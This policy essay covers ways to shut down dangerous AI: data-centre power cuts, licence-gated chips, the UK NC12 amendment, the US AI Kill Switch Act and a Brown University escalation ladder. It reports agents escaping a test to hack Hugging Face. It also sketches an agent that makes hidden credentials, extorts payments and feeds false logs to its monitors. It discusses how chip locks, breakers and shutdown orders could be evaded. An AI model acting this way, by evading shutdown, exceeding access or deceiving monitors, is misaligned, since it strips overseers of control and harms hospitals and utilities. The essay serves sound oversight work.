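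E-ISAC and SANS also suggest limiting each control-room workstation to part of the network, such as the breakers in the east, so that an intruder at one workstation could not switch off the west. A country could similarly divide its AI sites among several control rooms, but each additional room would have to be staffed and protected.

Local override is harder to apply to AI sites. In Ukraine it ended the attack because the crews wanted the power back on and were entitled to restore it. Anderson and Fuloria's householder is likewise the victim of a false command. At an AI site, the person at the breaker might work for a company that disputes the order, expects to lose $14 million a day and believes its system is harmless. If that person can close the breaker by hand, the company can end a lawful shutoff whenever it chooses.

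Removing the override would not fully solve this. An unwilling operator could run a cable around the breaker or disconnect the receiver before any order arrived, as the owners of offline inverters had done unintentionally. Inspectors would have to look for such bypasses. Without the override, the victims of a false shutoff would also have no quick way to end it.

A law could allow a more limited override, much as the emergency button on a prepayment meter releases only a fixed amount of energy. Staff might need a code from outside the company, such as from the grid operator's control room, to restore power to the racks. A sealed lever that sent an alert when used would deter misuse if the fine was well above what the site could earn by running.

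Alternatively, each shutoff order could expire after, say, six hours unless three key-holders renewed it. Someone who stole the keys once could then keep a site off for only about as long as the Ukrainian blackout lasted, if officials cancelled the keys before the order expired. But anyone who wanted the AI system running again could block the renewal and let the order expire.

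## Off switches built into AI chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building AI chips that stop computing unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Officials could then turn off an AI system's chips by blocking the renewal, without having to find them or cut their power. The operator couldn't lift this restriction with a command, which is possible with a power cap.

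### How a chip renews its permission

Petrie's design puts small circuits called security blocks into the chip. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner would probably pass to the authority. To approve further use, the authority signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and returns the result, which Petrie calls a licence. The block checks the signature using a matching public key that the manufacturer has wired into it. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, a stored count of the operations it may still perform. Each operation lowers the count by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

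The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permission, because a signature on one number isn't valid for another. With 128 random bits, a repeat is extremely unlikely even after trillions of permissions. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find nothing that could forge a permission.

The block stops when it receives no signal, as Salem's undervoltage trip was meant to. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip would lose any remaining allowance as soon as the thief unplugged it.

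### Why the chip needs thousands of blocks

An attacker with enough time and equipment could probably defeat a single lock on a chip, for instance by editing its circuit with an ion beam or disturbing the chip's voltage during the check. Petrie therefore spreads thousands of blocks through the chip and gives each one a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without permission, the attacker would have to get past thousands of them without damaging nearby circuits.

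Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government with its own chip experts is a more ambitious goal.

Thousands of identical blocks could share a flaw, as the breakers at Salem did, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. One design counts permissions instead of generating random numbers. Another uses no cryptography. In that design, the manufacturer would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authority a copy, and each permission would have to contain 50 of those bits, which the block would pick at random. After 100 permissions, someone who had recorded them all would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25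 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

Petrie reports no prototype or simulation. The size estimate seems fairly solid because it relies on circuits that other engineers have published, including a signature circuit with under 9,000 logic gates. No one knows how well the blocks would resist a real attack. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that faulty blocks could stop chips whose owners had permission to run them.

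### Data output, manufacture and keys

Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip. Petrie admits that this may worry operators, especially those who keep their data centres off outside networks. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so someone inspecting the messages couldn't tell whether they contained a secret. If 100,000 chips each sent 10 kilobytes twice a day, leaking a model with a terabyte of parameters would take 500 days, but a password would fit in one message.

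Outsiders would also have to trust the factory not to secretly add a way around the blocks. Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to examine their circuits. Auditors should also confirm that every route through the chip includes several blocks, because otherwise an attacker could write software that uses only the unguarded routes.

Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could sign unlimited permissions. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the secret key, the chips would stop permanently, so the authority would need backups in several places.

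### Compared with a power shutoff

| | Power shutoff | Off switch in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Known sites with the right equipment | Any chip with the blocks, wherever it is |
| Backup power | Can defeat a cut made in the wrong place | Makes no difference |
| Speed | Immediate, if the cut is downstream of all batteries | Hours or days, until the allowance runs out |
| Precision | A rack, a hall or a whole site | Single chips or one owner's chips |
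| Time to introduce | Technicians can add breakers to existing sites | Years, because it needs new chips |

Off switches in chips are more precise than power cuts because an authority could stop one company's chips and leave its neighbour's running in the same building. But a permission covers whatever the chip is computing, and Petrie leaves permissions for particular models or tasks to future work.

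The size of the allowance determines the delay. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block receives two permissions a day, so suppose that each permission covers 12 hours of work at full speed and that a site has 100,000 chips. Each chip renews when its allowance runs out, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. If the authority stops signing at noon, the chips have between zero and 12 hours left, or six on average. About 140 stop every minute, and the last stops at midnight. A large training run would falter almost at once because it needs its chips to work together. A finished model that needs only a few racks could move to the chips with the most allowance left and run until nearly midnight.

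The chip might run even longer, because the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours. At a tenth of full speed, a chip would take up to five days to use up a 12-hour allowance. The authority would also have to ration permissions to prevent operators from saving them up in quiet periods.

Chips with 10-minute permissions would stop before an AI system could copy a terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection, which takes about 13 minutes. But any communications failure longer than 10 minutes would also stop every chip. Petrie recommends permissions that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken link or carry the permissions to the site on a storage device. With a three-day permission, a chip could keep running for up to 72 hours after the authority decided to stop it.

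The two methods would work well together because the allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power. A brief cut at the racks would stop the computers at once, and they would stay off until the authority signed new permissions, even if the operator closed the breaker again. However, a site would also need new permissions for all its chips after an ordinary power failure.

Chips already in use would not have the blocks. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, unprotected chips would still provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6 percent after 40. That 6 percent would equal the computing power of all NVIDIA's chips at the start, so a dangerous system that could run on today's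 hardware could still run on the unprotected chips.

### Wider plans for halting AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses "off switch" much more broadly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term for all the technology, laws and institutions the world would need to halt dangerous AI development for years or decades. They believe the current course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want governments to build the off switch before they need it.

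Their paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, and many of those about the off switch concern authority. They ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, who would be in the chain of command, and how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. They also ask whether a data centre can be shut off in several independent ways, and how to prevent a misaligned AI system from using the switch against others. They treat electricity mainly as evidence. A site's power draw could help determine whether it needs monitoring, and power measurements could help inspectors who have little access to a cluster check that it is not developing dangerous AI.

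MIRI's list of technical requirements for a halt suggests that controls at data centres could come much sooner than controls in chips. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre restrictions their highest readiness rating, which means that no technological hurdles remain. They give controls built into hardware the lowest, which means that not even working prototypes exist. They call these ratings preliminary. They would shut down grids as a last resort, and otherwise monitor electricity use to confirm that closed chip factories stay closed.

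*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop training runs above an agreed amount of computation. One part is offline licensing, in which a chip receives a budget of operations and needs outside approval for more. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate later through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues say a firmware version of offline licensing could be ready within a year and run on existing chips, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Hardware that is hard to tamper with would take several years of research. A developer might also split a large training run into pieces that each stayed under the limit.

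The three plans rely mainly on controlling chips, but they would also use the electricity supply to detect and punish violations. Unusual energy use could reveal an unauthorised cluster, and governments could restrict violators' electricity or internet connections. A supply cap or a power shutoff would therefore support all three plans.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA opposes building remote off switches and backdoors into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they would create single points of failure and help hackers. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, he was under pressure from some US lawmakers, who wanted access to the chips, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that the chips already had backdoors.

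Reber points out that NVIDIA's processors work in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. He compares a built-in switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He favours optional software instead, used with the customer's knowledge and consent for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching.

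Supporters of chip controls can answer some of these objections with Petrie's design. Owners would know about the blocks and take part in every renewal, so the blocks would not be a secret backdoor. A permission to run need not reveal anything about the data on the chip, whereas Clipper let the government read people's messages. A hacker who stole the signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to turn them off. A law could also exempt the processors in scanners and radar.

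Reber's warning about single points of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without permission, but they all depend on the same authority. If attackers disabled that authority for longer than the allowances lasted, every chip would stop.

Foreign customers would also have to trust whoever signs the permissions, and they could object to American chips for the same reason the United States restricted foreign-made inverters. Petrie leaves open who would sign, and mentions domestic regulators or a group of countries under an international agreement.

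### US chip-security bills in late 2026

Congress has so far concentrated on finding chips rather than turning them off. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, described a plan to track them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that chips would contact a secure server, which would estimate their location from the signal's travel time. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence, a feature that would be much harder to build.

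The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, requires only a way to locate chips. It accepts inspections, sworn statements from companies or location signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

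By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, along with two others on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final text, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the act, although it has passed a defence act every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That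 week NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

Tracking could help officials find an unknown data centre and then cut its power, but the bill gives nobody a way to disable a diverted chip. Because the bill covers exports, it would also do little about an AI system running in the United States. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, that bill would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. If the chip checked only then, a system that was already running would be unaffected. To work as an off switch, the bill would therefore need licences that expire.

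## The British proposal to let ministers shut down data centres, 2026

Off switches in chips would take years to introduce, but a government could order an existing data centre to shut down as soon as it had the legal power. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed giving British ministers that power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and eleven other MPs from several parties backed it. The government rejected the idea in September.

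### What a minister could order, and when

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed "last-resort powers" for the Secretary of State, a senior minister. In an "AI security or operational emergency", the minister could order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems they use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise had affected a relevant computer system, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

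If an AI agent running in a British data centre broke into the electricity grid's control system, the minister could order the data centre to shut down, whether the agent had acted alone or on a criminal's instructions. The minister might not have to wait for the break-in, because the Bill's definition of a compromise includes anything that enables unauthorised access. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) repeats this definition.

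But the clause, known as new clause 12, covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. It would not cover a developer's unreleased model, however dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Miller recalls in *Cyber security*. If such a test had used unreleased models in a British data centre, new clause 12 probably would not have applied.

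As Sobel worded the amendment, the minister could act only after an AI system had become widely available and had contributed to a compromise. This weakens one of the campaign's claims. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the amendment would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

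### What the clause left to later regulations

New clause 12 would have allowed ministers to create the power later through regulations, which are detailed rules that ministers write. They would not have had to write any, but if they did, the clause set out some of what the regulations had to contain.

| Subject | Fixed by the clause | Left to the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Operators must have whatever they need to carry out an order | Which breakers, where, how fast and at whose expense |
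| Communication | A secure channel for the minister's use | The technology and any backup link |
| Drills | Regular exercises in receiving and carrying out an order | How often, and whether the power actually goes off |
| Restart | Incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence | Who decides that the site may resume |
| Penalties | Breaking the rules on these subjects is an offence | The size of the penalty |
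| Parliament | A report within seven days, and reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House | Nothing |

The clause doesn't require a remote switch. The minister could send an order over the secure channel, and staff at the site could open the breakers by hand. If the operator didn't cooperate, the regulations could let officials close the premises and turn off systems themselves when they reasonably believed that someone had committed an offence or was about to. But the clause doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order, so the regulations would have to add a duty to obey it.

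The clause gives operators weaker protections than Computer Weekly described when it reported that they would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The minister has to give written notice only after acting, and only when using the enforcement powers against a suspected offence. Operators can ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation only when those powers are used. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would have neither right under the clause, although it could presumably seek judicial review, the usual way to challenge a minister's decision. However, giving notice only afterwards avoids alerting the AI system in advance.

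### From the Commons to the Lords

When the House of Commons debated the Bill on 16 June, new clause 12 was in a group of about twenty proposed clauses, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs did not add the clause to the Bill. By 26 August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had tabled a revised version in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding.

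The peers' version covered emergencies caused by any AI system "operating from data centres", which would include unreleased models. It extended the duties to AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Adding the penalty changed the subsection numbering, but the duty to give notice still referred to subsection (6), which had covered enforcement powers in Sobel's text and now covered prison terms. The peers would have had to correct this reference for the clause to work as they intended.

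Clement-Jones argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown, and called his proposal a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Bill already allowed ministers to give organisations directions to protect national security. A minister might be able to use such a direction to turn off a data centre's equipment, but nobody would have installed a shutoff or practised using it beforehand.

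### The government's answer

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on Friday 11 September, as Lloyd (2026) reports in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson also said that companies are responsible for developing their products safely, and that the Bill would improve the cyber security of essential services, including data centres. Officials were considering more targeted measures.

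A month later, on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, shifted the emphasis away from the companies, telling MPs that the country could not rely solely on AI developers to assess and manage the risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said he would consider changes to the Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

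On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle the details in later regulations after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

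The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the Bill again in late November. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. The information might help officials recognise the next emergency, but as Miller describes it, the clause gives them no power to turn anything off.

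By early December a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the government's AI Security Institute had made AI more urgent for the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he promised to push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. The measures it describes do not include a domestic shutdown power.

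### Whether it helps to shut off Britain alone

The government's main objection holds for an AI system that attacks British hospitals from servers in another country. Shutting down British data centres would leave the attacker running and might turn off the computers that the hospitals' defenders were using. The objection also holds for a model that people around the world have already downloaded, since turning off the British copies would leave all the others running. These may well be the most likely cases because, as Narayan acknowledged in an October speech, other countries develop much of the technology that Britain depends on.

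The objection is much weaker when the dangerous system is running on machines in Britain. A criminal or a runaway agent could rent processors in a British data centre and attack a water company from there. Turning off the British machines would interrupt the attack even if the same model were running harmlessly in a dozen other countries. If the attack used 1,000 agents, 300 of them in Britain, a British order could stop those 300 at once, and other governments would have to deal with the remaining 700. A shutdown could also contain a system that escaped its developer's control in Britain, if it hadn't yet copied itself elsewhere.

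In a third kind of emergency, a British electricity company might rely on a faulty model running abroad. Cutting electricity in Britain would not turn the model off, but the company could stop using it. The government's own amendments from August would let ministers order an essential organisation, on national security grounds, to disable a supplier's product or stop using its service, whether the supplier was British or foreign. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments to the Bill in all.

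Miotti answers objections like the government's by saying that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on threats to national security on its own soil. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that the country is badly unprepared. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power was necessary but would solve only half the problem, because foreign suppliers could still cut Britain off. Civo would probably gain business if Britain relied less on foreign suppliers.

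The government showed that the power would not protect Britain from every dangerous AI system, but supporters mostly wanted control over machines in Britain. For those machines, the better arguments against the clause are the cost of the equipment, the danger that attackers would take over the switch, and the harm from a mistaken order. Legislators in the United States proposed a similar law in 2026, which would cover many more of the largest AI sites.

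### Backup power

Unlike Texas's disconnection rule, an order to shut down a data centre would cover backup power, because a site running on its generators is still operating.

For the equipment to be able to cut that power against the operator's will, the regulations would need to require breakers downstream of the backup supplies, and drills in which those breakers actually open. An exercise in which staff only receive a message and confirm that they know what to do would satisfy a loose reading of the clause, but it would not reveal a stuck breaker. Closing the premises would not be enough either, because the computers inside could keep running.

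### Tenants with nothing to do with AI

Many data centres rent space or computing power to other organisations. Suppose six tenants each draw 5 MW in one building, and a dangerous AI system is running on one tenant's servers. An order to shut down the building would also turn off the other five tenants' 25 MW of computing. If one of them was a hospital group, it would lose the systems it runs there.

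A shutdown order might disable the government's own systems. In the June debate, an MP said that about 55 percent of central government organisations have more than 60 percent of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers. Shutting down a large cloud site could therefore cause the disruption to essential services that the clause was meant to prevent. The clause doesn't require the minister to weigh the harm from a shutdown against the harm it would prevent, or even to choose the data centre where the dangerous system is running, although a court would probably object to an order that closed an unrelated site.

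Tenants who had no part in the incident would also have to wait, because the whole data centre could restart only after its operator had reported the incident and taken measures to prevent another. The clause makes no exception for these tenants and gives them no right to compensation. The regulations could address this by allowing a partial restart while a lock, like the one used on a breaker during repairs, kept the dangerous system's servers off.

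Ordering only the AI system to be shut down would spare the other tenants, but someone has to know which machines it is using. Where tenants bring their own servers, the building's operator can cut the power to one tenant's racks without knowing what is running on them. In a cloud data centre, one customer's work may be spread over servers shared with other customers. The company that deployed the model is more likely to know where it is running, which is a good reason for the duties that the Lords version places on AI providers.

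### Work that moves to another site

No single switch can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Cloud companies also design their services to survive the loss of a data centre, so their software might automatically move a model's work to other sites. To prevent this, a shutdown order would have to name the AI system as well as the data centre, and reach every operator running the system at about the same time.

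Both versions of the clause would allow an order against an AI system, but enforcing one abroad would be difficult. British courts generally assume that a law applies only within the United Kingdom unless Parliament has made clear that it applies elsewhere. The government's August amendments make this clear for directions about suppliers, which can require an organisation to act outside the country. The shutdown clause has no such wording, so a provider could argue that it had complied once it turned off its British servers, even if the model was still answering British users from servers in Ireland.

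Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. This power applies wherever the model's servers are, but it doesn't require providers to install shutoff equipment. A provider could also take its model off the European market and keep running it on its own computers.

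## The US AI Kill Switch Act and the legal route to cutting power

On 23 July 2026 US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the federal government order companies to slow or stop the AI models they run. The bill sets out much more of the procedure than the British clause did, including the events that justify an order and the company's right to appeal. It would not require any utility to cut off a data centre, and it doesn't mention electricity.

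### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. To be covered, a company must also operate the model or a system that includes it, offer it to outsiders through an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

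The revenue test leaves gaps. A company that spent $300 million training a model and released it in October might earn too little by December to be covered the next year. The bill would also not apply to a developer that kept its best model for internal use. However, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the department could widen them without new legislation.

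Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. The bill uses the word "inference", which means running a finished model. It doesn't expressly require a way to stop training, although the general duty to be able to shut the technology down might cover training too.

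The department must consider a graduated scale of measures when it writes the detailed rules. A company might first slow the model's answers or give it fewer processors, then disable one capability, such as running code, and suspend or shut down the whole model only if those steps weren't enough. The company might also move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

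### What would justify an order

The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events would count, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
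- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the department could act early. The fourth is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The order must be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over such an incident. However, a cautious company might report thousands of them.

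The exclusion for testing might have kept the bill from covering the Hugging Face attack, even though its sponsors cite that attack as a reason for the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but a model that outsiders couldn't use would still fall outside the definition of a covered company's product.

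### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Department issues an order | None |
| Company saves the model and its records, warns users and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Department answers | 5 days; silence counts as a refusal |
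| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Department reports to Congress | None |

After a company confirms that it has obeyed, the department must verify this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. An AI system that controlled the company's servers could fake the confirmation.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Cleanview estimates earnings of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a model running on about 600 to 730 MW would earn $20 million a day. A company running its model on more power than that could lose more money by obeying than by paying the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order would risk much more than a fine.

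Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the bill would not create a government-run switch or give the Department of Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. If a company refused to act or had lost control of its servers, the department would have to rely on inspectors and courts.

### Progress in Congress

By late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects may have improved on 18 November, when House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In August he argued on CNBC that AI models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

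Other American measures include the AI Emergency Button Act and a September 2026 California order to study a shutoff. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject any federal AI bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards. State authority matters for electricity because states regulate the utilities that supply most data centres.

### Six ways to stop a system

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what American officials could do if an AI system escaped its deployer's control. The deployer is the company that puts the model to use, which may not be the one that developed it. The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, which includes stopping the model and ends with cutting the grid supply.

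| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's behaviour | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or passwords that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
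| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the operator of a shared building | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

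Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. The Kill Switch Act deals mainly with rung 3. A remote shutoff wired to breakers between the batteries and the racks isn't on the ladder, probably because no American law requires one. Such a shutoff would have the same effect as rung 4 without needing the operator's consent.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it might be unable to act. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues therefore warn against treating simultaneous failures as an unlikely coincidence,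 because an adversarial system would try to cause them together.

### An agent in rented space

The paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system, because in an extreme emergency officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model (one whose parameters the developer doesn't publish) and fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose operator rents space to many customers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

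Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them. Then it starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

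The Kill Switch Act would probably fail here. The firm probably wouldn't earn $500 million a year from the agent, so the department couldn't order the firm to do anything unless the department had widened the definition. The developer might well be large enough, but it has no way to stop this copy. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry that out.

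The building's operator is best placed to stop the agent because it can cut power to only the firm's racks. Hosting contracts often let an operator suspend a customer whose equipment attacks other people, so a convincing call from the FBI might be enough. If the operator refused, perhaps because the firm insisted that its logs showed nothing wrong, officials would need a legal power to compel it.

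### The argument that people can always unplug it

Many people assume that someone could simply turn a dangerous system off. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", according to Axios. As an argument about electricity, this depends on five premises:

1. Someone notices that the system is out of control.
2. They find the machines that it is running on.
3. Someone has the authority to order the power cut.
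4. The cut reaches those machines.
5. No copy is running anywhere else.

The July attack shows how long detection can take. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July. Other accounts give 20 July. Detection therefore took at least eight days from the start of the attack, at one of the companies best placed to notice. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a one-terabyte model more than 800 times. If a company took eight days to detect an incident and then used the full 15 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for a report, the government might not learn of it for 23 days.

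Automatic monitoring and shutdown might cut the delay from eight days to minutes for behaviour that the monitor recognises. Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with another AI system monitoring its agents' reasoning. This would be less effective against an agent that had learned to hide its intentions, and the firm in the Brown example might not have such a monitor.

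The machines running a finished model are harder to find than those training one because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a finished model can run at smaller and less visible sites. In their example, the firm's lease would lead investigators to the right racks. An agent that had rented processors under several false names would be harder to trace, and investigators would need billing records from every cloud company it had used. The agent might also be using computers it had broken into. Those computers probably couldn't run a large model, so cutting their power would stop their owners' work and leave the agent running.

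### Who may lawfully order the cut

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. The main federal statute, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, largely supports this conclusion. It lets the Department of Energy issue orders in a war or an emergency, without notice or a hearing. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* lists the emergencies as a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, and "other causes". An escaped AI system might count under "other causes", but the statute authorises the department to require temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. These are all ways of supplying electricity, and the statute does not list disconnecting a customer among them.

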